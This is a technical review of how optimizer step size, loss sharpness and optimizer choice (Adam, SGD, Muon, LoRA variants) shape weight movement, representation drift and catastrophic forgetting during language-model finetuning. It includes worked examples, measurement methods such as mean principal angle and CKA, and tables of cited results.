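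Rofin and colleagues argue that runs with the same training loss have moved equivalent distances with respect to the finetuning objective. That describes how far the loss has fallen, but runs with equal loss can still differ in path length and direction. Here the net displacements are nearly equal by coincidence. Whether the extra 0.32 along the floor is harmful depends on how the pretraining loss curves in that direction.

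Larger steps do not always increase movement along flat directions. With η = 0.01, a single step takes x exactly to zero and lowers the loss to 0.49, while y moves by only 0.01. The small-step run needs 36 steps to reach that loss, and y moves by 0.035 in that time. Movement along y becomes large only when η is close to the stability limit. A real network has many steep directions with different curvatures, so no single step size can minimize the loss along all of them in one step. Still, the example gives a reason to expect a threshold in the effect of step size, and a finetuning run far below its stability limit may show almost no effect.

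### Adam's early movement

In plain gradient descent with a fixed η, higher curvature produces longer steps because the gradient is larger at the same distance from a minimum. Adam removes most of this effect.

Adam's update is ηm̂/√v̂. Multiplying every gradient by c multiplies both m̂ and √v̂ by c, so the update stays the same. As Kingma and Ba explain in *Adam* (2014), each weight's step is therefore at most about η, whatever the size of the gradient. The main exception is a weight whose gradient was zero at every earlier step. With Adam's default settings, its first step can be as large as 3.2η.

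Multiplying the finetuning loss by ten makes every gradient and curvature ten times as large, so the loss surface is ten times sharper. Gradient descent then takes steps ten times as long and may become unstable. Adam follows the same path as before, apart from the tiny effect of ε, so its weights move no further.

Adam's step length depends on how consistent the gradients are. *Dissecting Adam* (2017) separates the update into a direction, given by the gradient's sign, and a magnitude, which falls as the gradient becomes noisier relative to its mean. If a weight's gradient stays the same, Adam moves the weight by η at every step, or ηT after T steps. If the gradient is pure noise, the steps form a random walk and the weight typically ends about η√T from where it started.

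For a model with a billion weights and 500 steps at η = 10⁻⁵, consistent gradients would move each weight by 0.005, for a total displacement of about 158. Gradients that were pure noise would move a typical weight by 0.00022, for a total of about 7. The size of the gradients doesn't affect either figure, and curvature matters only if it changes how consistent the gradients are.

Gradients in real training seem to be very noisy. If they were pure noise, Adam with β₁ = 0.9 would take steps with a root-mean-square size of √(0.1/1.9) = 0.23η per weight, and *AdaMuon* (2025) cites a measured value of about 0.2η. For runs of roughly 500 to 2,000 steps, *ArchitectureIQ* (2026) approximates Adam's cumulative movement over T steps as ηT. SGD's cumulative movement is the sum of η‖g‖ over the steps, so it depends on the gradients. Because noisy steps partly cancel, ηT is better read as a total for the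 steps than as the net distance moved.

Glentis, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training*, measured how much this matters in a language model with 130 million weights trained from scratch. They tuned the two optimizers separately, which gave η = 0.003 for Adam and 0.5 for SGD with momentum. Although SGD's η was more than 150 times as large, its weights stayed within a region around their starting point about 50 times smaller than Adam's, and its updates were about 100 times smaller. During training, the norm of a layer's weights was typically 10³ to 10⁵ times the norm of its gradient. At a ratio of 10⁴, an SGD step with η = 0.5 changes the weights by about 0.005% of their norm.

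Glentis and colleagues found that SGD's step size η is limited largely by sudden gradient spikes and by very uneven gradients in the output layer. Clipping these gradients let them train at η between 100 and 300, and in a 7-billion-parameter model the gap between SGD's and Adam's validation loss shrank from over 50% to about 2.3%. A large part of the difference between the optimizers therefore comes from how far each one can move the weights.

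This weakens the simple claim that sharpness makes the weights move further during finetuning with AdamW. If we finetune a sharp and a flat base model for the same number of steps with the same schedule, one model's weights can move further than the other's only if its gradients are more consistent from step to step. Near the stability limit, high curvature can even shorten Adam's steps. If a weight's gradient keeps its size but flips sign at each step, the running average shrinks to a nineteenth of the gradient's size, which reduces the step from η to η/19.

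The factor 1/(1 − η/η_c) still applies when we compare the two models at the same finetuning loss, so a sharper model may need more steps, and a longer path, to reach that loss. Sharpness could also change the direction in which the weights move, or make the representations more sensitive to a given change in the weights.

### The optimizer's effect on direction

Adam also takes a different route from gradient descent when η is tiny. In the valley with curvatures 100 and 1, an idealised Adam that moves both weights by exactly η at every step goes from (1, 1) straight along the diagonal to the minimum. By the time the loss reaches 0.96, each weight has moved 0.86. This is about forty times as far along the floor as gradient descent with small steps, and shrinking η does not change that ratio. Adam's rescaling removes the bias toward steep directions that keeps small-step gradient descent near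 the valley wall, at least when the valley lies along the axes.

Muon differs again. It adjusts a whole weight matrix at once and makes the update about equally strong along every direction in which the momentum acts. To compare the directions of Muon and AdamW updates fairly, we first have to match their lengths. *Muon Can Outperform Dedicated Continual Learning Methods* (2026) derives the rule for an m × n matrix:

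η_Muon = η_AdamW √max(m, n)

For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, Muon's η should be 64 times AdamW's to match AdamW's step size, assuming that AdamW's RMS step is η per weight. If that step is instead about 0.2η, as in the measurement that *AdaMuon* cites, the Muon steps will be five times too long.

*Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) compares full finetuning runs by the cosine distance between the finetuned and pretrained weights, which measures change in direction and ignores length. Muon's distance was 5.6 to 7.4 times Adam's on mathematics and code, but 0.65 to 0.75 times Adam's on commonsense questions. Since the order of the two optimizers reversed with the task, we can't predict this distance from the optimizer alone. A different pattern of movement also doesn't always lead to more forgetting. In reinforcement-learning runs, *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers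 Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) found clear differences between the weight changes that Muon and AdamW produced but no systematic difference in forgetting.

### Lazy and rich training

Besides distance and direction, we can ask whether the network changes the features it uses or only recombines the ones it has. For weights close to their starting values w₀, the output is approximately

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x)ᵀ(w − w₀)

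The first-order approximation of the network around its starting weights w₀ is a linear model in w − w₀ whose features are the derivatives ∇f(w₀, x). Training is in the lazy regime when this approximation stays accurate throughout, so the features hardly change. It is in the rich regime when the derivatives change substantially and the network develops new features. *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2020) calls the lazy regime the kernel regime. These features are related to, but different from, the internal activations that researchers use to measure feature drift.

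Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, give a test for small steps. Training is lazy if a step lowers the loss by a much larger fraction than it changes the derivatives. For squared error, this happens when the following ratio is far below 1:

(output error) × (size of the second derivative of f) / (size of the first derivative)²

For the two-weight network with output w₁w₂, the second derivative has size 1 and the first derivative has squared length w₁² + w₂², so the ratio is the error divided by w₁² + w₂². This sum is also the network's sharpness at a minimum. When we finetune towards a target of 1.1, the ratio is 0.05 starting from (1, 1) and 0.001 starting from (10, 0.1). Following gradient flow to the new target changes the first derivative by about 5% in the first case and 0.1% in the second.

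With very small steps, the sharper version of this network is therefore the lazier one, because its output is so sensitive to one weight that a tiny change in it is enough to fit the new data. This contradicts the claim that sharpness increases feature change. That claim can hold only if the step size is large enough for the sharper network to overshoot, as this one did with η = 0.1.

### Diagonal linear networks

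The diagonal linear network is the simplest model where we can follow the change of regime exactly. It predicts an output from d input features with coefficients βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ, where each uᵢ and vᵢ is a trainable weight. When there are fewer training examples than features, many sets of coefficients fit the data perfectly, and the training method determines which one the network reaches.

Woodworth and colleagues analysed gradient flow from initial weights of scale α. A large α gives lazy training, which ends at the exact solution with the smallest sum of squared coefficients and spreads the prediction over many features. A small α gives rich training, which ends near the solution with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients and tends to use few features. The rich regime is hard to reach fully because α must be exponentially small, whereas a moderately large α is enough for the lazy regime.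 When the true answer uses only a few features, the rich solution needs a number of examples that grows with the logarithm of d, while the lazy solution needs a number proportional to d.

Even, Pesme and colleagues (2023), in *(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks*, added finite steps and mini-batches. They proved that the network ends up as if it had started gradient flow from a different scale, the effective initialisation, which larger steps make smaller. A short calculation shows why. Let r be the slope of the loss with respect to one coefficient β = uv. One step of size η changes the two weights to

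u′ = u − ηrv
v′ = v − ηru

Squaring and subtracting gives

u′² − v′² = (1 − η²r²)(u² − v²)

The quantity u² − v² sets the scale α. Gradient flow keeps u² − v² fixed, but each finite step multiplies it by 1 − η²r², so training becomes richer as it goes on. Because r is squared, positive and negative slopes have the same effect.

Under the same equations, training can erase a feature that the new task does not need. Suppose noise makes the slope for such a feature alternate between r and −r, so that it averages to zero. Each pair of steps then multiplies both u and v by exactly 1 − η²r². If ηr is 0.1, the coefficient uv falls to 37% of its original value after 100 steps. With η ten times smaller and ten times as many steps, it falls only to 90%. The average gradient is zero in both runs, and the product of η and the number of steps is the same, so the extra shrinkage comes entirely from the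 larger steps.

Even and colleagues show that, for randomly generated inputs, the total shrinkage of the effective initialisation grows roughly with the step size η divided by the batch size. The shrinkage can become arbitrarily large near the largest step size that still converges, because the weights keep oscillating and the loss falls slowly.

Mini-batch noise also determines which features shrink, so large steps do not always favour the features that the new task needs. In sparse-regression experiments, large steps helped SGD find the few correct features but made full-batch gradient descent worse at it. The shrinkage is spread fairly evenly over the features with single-example batches, but with the full batch it is concentrated on the features that the task uses, because those are the ones whose weights oscillate.

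Rofin and colleagues adapted the model to finetuning, using a network with 100 coefficients. The pretrained solution used features 23 to 66 and the finetuning task used features 0 to 45, so they shared features 23 to 45. Starting from the pretrained solution, they ran mini-batch SGD with different step sizes until the training loss was close to zero, and repeated the experiment ten times. Small steps fit the new data while leaving the network close to its pretrained features, whereas large steps erased much of features 46 to 66, which only the pretrained solution had used.

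This is good evidence that step size alone can cause forgetting at equal training loss, since the data, model and starting weights were the same. It also agrees with the theory, although Even and colleagues' theorem does not strictly cover a pretrained start because it assumes a network whose output starts at zero.

The evidence about sharpness is weaker. Rofin and colleagues compared two runs with the same step size but different initial sharpness, measured by the trace of the Hessian. The run that spent more time in sharp regions forgot more. But in a diagonal network, the trace is a weighted sum of the uᵢ² + vᵢ². Two networks with the same coefficients can therefore differ in sharpness only if their u and v weights are balanced differently, and that balance also affects how lazy training is. With small enough steps, the sharper network could forget less. Repeating the comparison over a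 range of step sizes would show whether, and where, the effect of sharpness reverses.

### Curvature and the best step size for low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) offers a test of curvature in language models. It freezes each pretrained weight matrix W and trains a small correction, so that the layer uses

W + sBA

Here A has r rows and B has r columns, with r much smaller than the dimensions of W, and s is a fixed scaling factor. Standard LoRA starts with B = 0 and random values in A. Several variants start from other values of A and B and subtract their product from W, which leaves the model's function unchanged at the start. These different starting points give models that compute the same function but have different curvature with respect to the trained weights.

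Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, tuned the step size separately for standard LoRA and nine variants. On Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 600 million weights, finetuned on mathematics, the best accuracies of all ten methods were within 0.84 percentage points of each other, but their best step sizes differed widely. For the five variants that change the initial values, they then estimated λmax, the largest eigenvalue of the finetuning loss's Hessian, at the start of finetuning. The table shows their results for one type of attention matrix, relative to standard LoRA. The last column is the product of the two ratios, which would be 1 in every row if the best η were exactly proportional to 1/λmax.

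| Variant | How it sets the initial A and B | λmax | Best η | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Init[AB] | both random | about 2 | 1/1.8 | 1.1 |
| MiLoRA | weakest components of W | about 2 | 1/3.2 | 0.6 |
| PiSSA | strongest components of W | about 10 | 1/10 | 1.0 |
| OLoRA | orthogonal decomposition of W | up to 100 | 1/18.2 | up to 5.5 |
| LoRA-GA | components of the first gradient | up to 100 | 1/18.2 | up to 5.5 |

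When finetuning starts at a sharper point in the loss landscape, the best step size is clearly smaller, though the relationship is only roughly proportional. This is some of the most direct evidence that curvature at the start of finetuning matters for step size in a language model.

Other results from the same study do not fit a simple stability limit. When Lee and colleagues finetuned Llama-2-7B at η = 1.1 × 10⁻³, PiSSA still reached 27.8% on mathematics and 26.9% on code, while every other method fell to near zero on at least one of the two. If initial sharpness set the limit, PiSSA should have failed first. On Gemma-3-1B, the best η for standard LoRA rose from 2 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.1 × 10⁻³ as the batch size increased from 16 to 128, although the Hessian of the full loss at the start does not depend on batch size. Lee and colleagues measured ordinary sharpness, but the stability of an adaptive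 optimizer depends on preconditioned sharpness.

Some differences in curvature come from the way LoRA represents the correction, and a sharper adapter need not move the model any differently if the step size η is suitably smaller. *The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* (2026) derives that, with B = 0, the curvature grows with the square of the scaling factor s. Doubling s therefore makes the adapter's loss surface four times as sharp. The first gradient step changes the full weight matrix W by −ηs²GAᵀA, where G is the gradient with respect to W, so doubling s and cutting η to a quarter leaves that step exactly the same.

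The best step size η can also vary with LoRA rank when the initial curvature does not. In *A Fine-Grained Analysis of the LoRA Fine-Tuning Landscape* (2026), ranks 4 and 64 start with identical curvature, measured in a shared set of directions for the product BA, because BA is zero in both cases. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) predicts that, with a scaling factor of 1, the best η falls as 1/√r, so rank 64 needs a quarter of the step size of rank 4. With a factor of 1/r, the best η should not depend on rank. These differences come from the scaling of A and B, since the loss surface around the pretrained model is the same.

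Lee and colleagues measured accuracy on the finetuning tasks but did not report how far the merged weights moved or how much the models forgot. A useful follow-up would finetune the same model from several of these starting points, both at a common step size η and at each one's best η, and compare how far and in which direction the merged weights W + sBA move. If curvature affects this movement, the results should differ between starting points at the common η. If most of the difference comes from scaling, it should largely disappear when each starting point uses its best η.

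## How representations change with step size and sharpness

Moving the weights a given distance can change a network's internal representations a great deal or hardly at all. Rofin and colleagues attribute forgetting to feature drift, so their account requires measuring that drift directly.

### The mean principal angle

In a transformer, each token has a running vector called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to it. To compare a base model with its finetuned version, Rofin and colleagues record this vector at the same layer of both models and stack the recordings into two matrices, with one row per recorded vector. They then compute the mean principal angle (MPA):

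1. Subtract the average row from each matrix, which leaves only the variation between inputs.
2. Find the k directions along which each model's activations vary most. These are the top k right singular vectors of the centred matrix, and they span the model's main activation subspace.
3. Write these directions as the rows of two matrices, Q_base and Q_FT, and compute the singular values σ₁, …, σₖ of Q_base Q_FTᵀ. Each σᵢ is the cosine of an angle between the two subspaces.
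4. Average the angles:

MPA = (1/k) Σ arccos σᵢ

The result is 0 when the subspaces coincide and π/2 radians, or 90 degrees, when they are perpendicular.

For example, suppose a layer has three coordinates and the base model's centred activations are (2, 0, 0), (−2, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 0). With k = 2, the main directions are the first two axes. Finetuning does not change the first pair but tilts the second pair by 30 degrees, to (0, 0.87, 0.5) and (0, −0.87, −0.5). The product Q_base Q_FTᵀ has 1 and 0.87 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The two angles are 0 and 30 degrees, so the MPA is 15 degrees, or 0.26 radians.

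The MPA can be zero even when the activations change. Rotating all four base activations by 90 degrees within their plane changes every one of them but not the plane. Adding the same vector to every activation also leaves the MPA at zero, because centring removes that vector. The MPA also depends on the choice of k. If the last direction included and the first one left out have almost the same variance, a slight change can swap them and add an angle of 90 degrees. *One Model to Translate Them All?* (2026) compares finetuned translation models using the median principal angle, which a single swap affects less than the mean.

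A more common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares which inputs look similar to each other in the two models. If X and Y are the centred activation matrices, K = XXᵀ and M = YYᵀ contain the dot products between all pairs of rows, and

CKA = tr(KM) / √(tr(K²) tr(M²))

CKA is 1 when the two patterns of dot products match, as they do in the example above, because the tilt leaves every dot product unchanged. The tilt could still affect the network's output, since later layers respond to particular directions.

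Rofin and colleagues found CKA too noisy during finetuning to be informative. This may be because finetuning often changes CKA so little. In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that CKA between the base and SFT versions of OLMo-2 32B was above 0.98 up to layer 56 and about 0.94 in the final layer. If the whole effect is a few hundredths, small sampling errors can hide the differences between step sizes. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) shows that a popular way of estimating CKA can give very low values for perfectly aligned representations when it uses too few inputs and neurons. Researchers can record every neuron of a language model, but they still have to sample the inputs.

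To check the MPA, Rofin and colleagues compared it with a measure based on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a separate network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these features correspond to recognisable concepts. Using public SAEs for Gemma 3 1B with about 16,000 features, they measured the distance between the base and finetuned models' features at four layers. This distance correlated almost perfectly with the MPA during finetuning, though we would expect some correlation because both measures grow as finetuning proceeds. The distance was also larger for larger steps at equal training loss. Since the step-size effect appears in both measures, it is unlikely to be an artefact of measuring angles.

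In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) trained the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In layer 22, the activations before and after finetuning had a cosine similarity of 0.960, but their sparse autoencoder (SAE) features had a cosine similarity of only 0.557, so comparing only the activations could have missed most of the change.

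### Drift and forgetting at equal training loss

In their main experiment, Rofin and colleagues finetuned OLMo 1, OLMo 2, Hubble and Gemma 3, each with about a billion weights. The two datasets were the preferred replies from Anthropic-HH, a collection of human judgments about pairs of assistant replies, and Tülu 3, a collection of instructions and answers. They trained with AdamW and a batch size of 256, warmed η up over 20 steps, and then held it constant. They checked validation every 500 steps and stopped a run after three checks without improvement or after 30,000 steps. To measure forgetting, they averaged accuracy on six multiple-choice benchmarks of science and commonsense knowledge.

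On Anthropic-HH, every model lost accuracy on the benchmarks. At any given training loss, the runs with larger steps had lower scores and larger MPAs.

On Tülu 3, scores fell quickly at the start and then stayed almost level while the training loss kept falling. On Anthropic-HH, the MPA kept growing as the loss fell, and Rofin and colleagues describe the results on the two datasets as qualitatively similar. If the MPA also kept growing on Tülu 3, much of the later drift there did little to reduce accuracy.

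Part of the drop from the base model's score could come from formatting, because the finetuned models were tested with a chat template and the base model without one. All the finetuned models used the template, so formatting doesn't explain the differences between step sizes.

A more serious limitation is that two models with equal training loss may not be equally good at the new task. Rofin and colleagues matched training loss to compare solutions that fit the finetuning data equally well, and they don't recommend how to trade forgetting against test performance. Other experiments suggest that this trade-off is real. In *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging* (2025), lowering the step size helped a robot-control model keep its general skills. The model still did well on familiar versions of the new task but became worse at unfamiliar ones. *Tune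 for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) found that larger steps could improve Llama-3.1-8B's performance on the new task while substantially weakening its earlier abilities.

Some of the extra drift may therefore be useful learning that the training loss doesn't measure. Comparing runs at equal test performance would show how much of the forgetting developers could avoid by lowering the step size.

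### Inside the first hundred updates

When Rofin and colleagues finetuned OLMo 1, the MPA rose rapidly in the first steps. Runs with larger steps soon had larger angles, although the training losses were still similar. To find out why, they examined each of the first 100 updates. For an update from θₜ to θₜ₊₁, they measured the finetuning loss and the MPA at the points

(1 − α)θₜ + αθₜ₊₁, for α between 0 and 1

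The point α = 0.5, for example, shows what half the step would have done. *A Walk with SGD* (2018) had used the same technique to study the loss between successive steps.

On average, the loss was convex in α, while the MPA grew roughly in a straight line. Convexity means that each further stretch of the step lowers the loss by less than the stretch before it, and may eventually raise it. If ℓ(α) is the loss at α, the movement per unit of loss removed is

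α / [ℓ(0) − ℓ(α)]

This ratio grows with α as long as the loss stays below its starting value. The MPA is proportional to α, so the drift per unit of loss removed grows the same way.

Suppose a full step lands at the lowest point of a parabola, lowering the loss by 0.10 and raising the MPA by 0.010 radians. Half the step would lower the loss by 0.075 and raise the MPA by 0.005 radians. At that rate, lowering the loss by 0.10 would raise the MPA by 0.0067 radians, a third less than with the full step.

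The earlier distance formula shows that, for a parabola, even very small steps would only halve the drift per unit of loss removed, compared with the full step. So if the steps never overshoot the lowest point along their line, this mechanism can explain at most a twofold difference in drift between large and small steps. A larger difference would require overshooting or a second cause.

### Starting from later checkpoints

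Rofin and colleagues then fixed η and finetuned from different pretraining checkpoints. Later checkpoints were sharper, according to their noise-based estimate. Updates from these checkpoints were more likely to overshoot the point of lowest loss along the update direction, and the MPA rose more steeply with step length. Raising η had produced the same pattern, so they concluded that step size and sharpness are coupled.

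The overshooting fits the earlier formula, in which only the product ηλ matters, but the steeper rise in MPA needs a different explanation. AdamW's step length depends little on the size of the gradients, so the later checkpoints' weights probably didn't move much further per step. More likely, the same amount of movement changed their representations more.

That would make sharpness a sign of how sensitive the representations are, not a cause of larger weight changes. To confirm this, we would need to measure the length of each update and the size of the weights alongside the change in MPA. Weight size matters because a fixed step is a larger fraction of small weights and can change the layer's output more.

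The argument from step size and sharpness to drift therefore rests on four premises:

- Along each update, the loss is convex in step length.
- Along each update, the MPA grows in proportion to step length.
- Drift from separate updates adds up over a run.
- Later checkpoints behave differently because they are sharper.

### Convex loss and linear drift

There is good evidence that the loss is convex along update directions. *Empirically explaining SGD from a line search perspective* (2021) measured the full-batch loss along 10,000 lines in the directions of SGD's updates and found it almost parabolic near the current weights. *On the Relation Between the Sharpest Directions of DNN Loss* (2018) found that a typical SGD step crosses the minimum along the sharpest direction, and that the step's component in that direction would by itself raise the loss on average. Both papers used SGD, so the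 measurements with AdamW by Rofin and colleagues are more directly relevant. The loss may not be convex along every update, but how much it falls over a run depends on the average across updates.

The linear rise in MPA can hold only over short distances, because the angle cannot exceed 90 degrees. In *What a Weight Update Buys*, Shiromani (2026) measured something similar over longer distances. He finetuned Qwen2.5-0.5B for 600 steps at three step sizes and used the KL divergence to estimate how much each checkpoint's weight change altered the model's next-token predictions. If predictions changed in proportion to the distance moved, doubling the distance would quadruple the divergence. In his SFT runs, the fitted trends imply that doubling the distance multiplied the divergence by only about 1.5 to 2.

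Movement later in a run therefore seems to change the predictions less than movement at the start. This agrees with the MPA, which rises quickly at first and then more slowly, although predictions and internal representations can change at different rates.

Numerical rounding can also break the proportionality at very small step sizes. Many training programs store weights in a 16-bit format called bfloat16 and don't keep a more precise copy. An update then has no effect if it is less than half the gap between neighbouring numbers in that format. In Shiromani's runs with this setup, 99% of the weights never moved at η = 5 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 36–46% at 5 × 10⁻⁵. A small step size may then preserve features partly because most weights cannot change. Experiments on step size should therefore keep a 32-bit copy of the weights.

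### Whether the drift adds up

If we always measure the MPA from the base model, its changes over successive updates add up exactly to the final MPA. An update that moves the representations back towards the base model counts as negative, so cancellation isn't a problem when we add up the full steps of a completed run.

Half of each step in one run may not predict a run with half the step size, because the second run would take more steps, visit different weights and compute different gradients. *A Walk with SGD* found signs that successive updates bounce between the walls of a valley, so part of each long step undoes the one before. Shorter steps may bounce less, so that less of their movement cancels, as in the earlier valley with curvatures 100 and 1. Adding up drift per step without accounting for this cancellation would exaggerate the effect of η.

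*Why Constrained Updates Still Forget* (2026) notes that, to first order, each update u changes the loss on old tasks by gᵀu, where g is the gradient of that loss at the current weights. These changes can be positive or negative, so the final distance from the base weights doesn't determine their sum.

Successive steps may also be nearly unrelated, so that they neither reinforce nor cancel each other. In *Collapse, Repair, and Drift*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) finetuned three speech-recognition models on Chinese dialects. In the runs that converged, the cosine similarity between a given dialect's gradients at neighbouring steps approached zero.

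If AdamW's steps point in unrelated directions, its net movement grows as η√T, where η is the step size and T is the number of steps. Cutting η to a tenth and taking ten times as many steps would then reduce the movement by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. Large steps could therefore cause more drift through gradient noise alone, even if curvature had no effect. Repeating the equal-loss comparison with much larger batches, which have less gradient noise, would test this explanation.

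Wang and colleagues also tested, without warmup, whether the first few steps determine later forgetting. At η = 10⁻⁴, error rates on both the dialects and standard Mandarin rose sharply at the start in all three models. Two models recovered and learned the dialects about as well as they had at 10⁻⁵, but remained worse at Mandarin. The researchers then retrained these two at 10⁻⁴ with altered early updates. Each new run at first followed a scaled version of the original run's updates, gradually switched to its own, and returned to ordinary finetuning after step 70 of 391.

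The altered runs avoided the early surge in errors, but their Mandarin error rates later drifted towards those of the original runs, so early disruption was not necessary for lasting forgetting. The result suggests that avoiding early disruption is not enough to prevent forgetting if the step size remains large afterwards. We can't tell from recognition errors alone whether the altered runs also avoided the early feature drift.

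### Checkpoint age is not only sharpness

A later checkpoint has seen more data, usually has a lower pretraining loss, and may have larger or smaller weights. It may also have more specialised features to lose. Any of these differences could make its representations change faster during finetuning.

The overshooting alone doesn't show that curvature is higher at later checkpoints either. Whether a step overshoots depends on the curvature along the update relative to the slope. A later checkpoint may already do better on the finetuning data and have a gentler slope. The same step would then overshoot even if the curvature were no higher.

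The sharpness estimate also comes from pretraining text, while the overshooting happens on the finetuning loss. To separate the effects of sharpness and age, we could compare checkpoints of different ages with equal sharpness on the finetuning loss, or branches of one pretraining run trained on equal amounts of data but with different sharpness.

Sharpness after finetuning is not a useful substitute for sharpness at the start, because we can't infer from it how far a model's features have drifted. In *Exploring Representation Invariance in Finetuning* (2025), a method that kept vision models' representations close to the originals ended in flatter minima than full finetuning did. The largest rise in loss within a small radius averaged 0.0158, compared with 0.0271 for full finetuning. In the CLIP models discussed earlier, by contrast, flatter minima went with larger steps and probably with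 more feature change.

### When and where representations change

Much of the change also came early in other experiments. In *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026) finetuned four models with 1 to 7 billion weights on preferred replies from the same Anthropic dataset, using LoRA and a step size of 2 × 10⁻⁴. They treated the activations for a set of prompts as a cloud of points and tracked how its clusters and loops changed.

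Representations changed fastest around step 20 in Gemma 3 1B and between steps 5 and 10 in Mistral-7B and Phi-3-mini. Simpler measures, such as the movement of the cloud's centre, also showed an early burst. The three base models refused harmful requests about as often as before, so a large early change in representations doesn't always produce an obvious change in behaviour. Since Malhotra and colleagues used only one step size, their results don't show whether a smaller step size would have weakened the burst or only delayed it.

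Chopra also found change concentrated early in training on three tasks. After 400 of 2,000 training examples, cosine similarity in layer 22 had completed 73–80% of its eventual fall, and the SAE features had completed 59–81% of theirs. These runs had no warmup, which may have made the early change larger.

The largest changes tend to appear in the later layers. In OLMo-2 32B, Zhao and colleagues found that the average activation moved by less than 1 unit in most layers but by more than 12 near the end. The MPA does not measure this kind of shift because it centres the activations. In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026), full finetuning to identify who did what to whom in a sentence lowered CKA to between 0.25 and 0.49 in the deeper layers.

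This pattern comes partly from the architecture. Each layer works on the sum of all earlier layers' outputs, so changes can accumulate with depth even if every layer's weights change equally. But Zhao and colleagues also found larger changes in the attention weights of the top layers, so accumulation probably doesn't explain the whole pattern.

Step size can affect how much the later layers change. *Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP* (2026) used entropy to measure how widely each layer of the image model CLIP spreads its attention. Full finetuning at large step sizes narrowed attention, mostly in later layers. On a dataset of pet photographs at η = 5 × 10⁻⁵, entropy in layer 12 fell by 20.29% with full finetuning and by 11.53% with LoRA. The same step size can therefore produce different amounts of drift depending on which weights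 finetuning updates.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the top layers are the main site of forgetting because they change most, but a large change in a layer is weak evidence of its importance. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, estimated which components mattered most to a finetuned model's task by corrupting its inputs and tracing the effect on its answers. The layers with the most important components were generally not those that had changed most. They looked at components for the new task, not for forgotten abilities.

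A change can also originate far from where it is easiest to see. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) studied how finetuning alters language models' judgments of whether a German text was written by a person or an AI. In two models with public checkpoints from each training stage, the judgments changed during SFT. He combined the lower layers of one checkpoint with the upper layers of another and traced the change mainly to weights in the early layers.

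Laubrock then transplanted activations between checkpoints. From the middle layers onward, transplanting activations at positions after the text, where the model processes the question and prepares its answer, transferred the change, but transplanting those at the text's own positions did not. An MPA computed over all positions could largely miss such a change, and the layer with the largest angle does not necessarily contain the weights responsible for it.

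## What a given movement costs in forgetting

Finetuning can change a model's weights or features a lot without damaging its old abilities. We can estimate the damage by measuring how the pretraining loss changes along the displacement u from the base weights to the finetuned weights.

### The quadratic formula and its assumptions

To second order, finetuning changes the pretraining loss by gᵀu + ½uᵀHu, where g and H are that loss's gradient and Hessian at the base checkpoint. Dropping the slope term, which is small after pretraining, gives the formula introduced earlier:

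forgetting ≈ ½κ‖u‖²

Doubling the directional curvature κ doubles the forgetting, and doubling the distance quadruples it.

In practice g is small but not zero, so we can drop the slope term only if the move is long enough. Suppose the slope along u is 0.01 and κ is 2. After a move of length 0.01, the two terms are equal in size. After a move of length 0.1, the slope term is a tenth of the curvature term. For very short moves the slope term is the larger one, and if the loss slopes downhill along u, finetuning lowers the pretraining loss slightly.

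The formula is also accurate only if the move is short enough for the curvature to stay roughly constant. For example, the loss log cosh x has a curvature of 1 at its minimum, x = 0, and the curvature falls towards zero further out. At x = 0.5, the formula gives 0.125, about 4% too high. At x = 3, it gives 4.5, almost twice the true value of 2.31.

Within this range, two displacements of equal length can have very different costs. Consider again the two runs in the valley with curvatures of 100 along x and 1 along y. Their final losses and net displacements were nearly equal, but the large steps moved the weights much further along y. Now suppose their starting point, (1, 1), is the minimum of a quadratic pretraining loss, which also has one steep direction and one flat one:

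| Pretraining curvature | Forgetting with small steps | Forgetting with large steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 along x, 100 along y | 0.43 | 5.46 |
| 100 along x, 1 along y | 40.6 | 38.6 |

In the first case, the large steps cause almost 13 times as much forgetting because they move the weights along a direction that is flat for the finetuning loss and steep for the pretraining loss. In the second case, they cause slightly less forgetting. We can't tell which case we are in from the distance moved or the finetuning loss.

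### Tests on language models

Watts and colleagues tested the formula on language models with 60 million weights, which they pretrained on 12 to 192 billion tokens and finetuned on StarCoder, a collection of source code. They trained some base models with AdamW and others with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which produces flatter models. For each finetuning run, they put the actual displacement into the formula and compared the prediction with the pretraining loss measured after finetuning.

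The formula usually predicted too much forgetting. It was accurate at small finetuning step sizes and became less accurate as the step size grew. It was also less accurate for base models pretrained for longer or with AdamW rather than SAM.

In these runs, ½κ‖u‖² was a rough upper bound on forgetting. Lowering this bound is useful, but it doesn't guarantee a proportional fall in forgetting. If the formula predicts twice as much forgetting for one model as for another, and both predictions are far too high, the two models could forget almost the same amount. The formula is also least accurate after long pretraining and large finetuning steps, the conditions most closely associated with catastrophic overtraining.

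Watts and colleagues then measured κ after finetuning at a step size of 4 × 10⁻⁴. κ rose with the length of pretraining, but more slowly for the SAM models, whose κ was lower throughout. Base models pretrained with larger peak step sizes also had lower κ. Watts and colleagues conclude that these models forget less because the pretraining loss is flatter along the finetuning direction, not because finetuning moves them a shorter distance.

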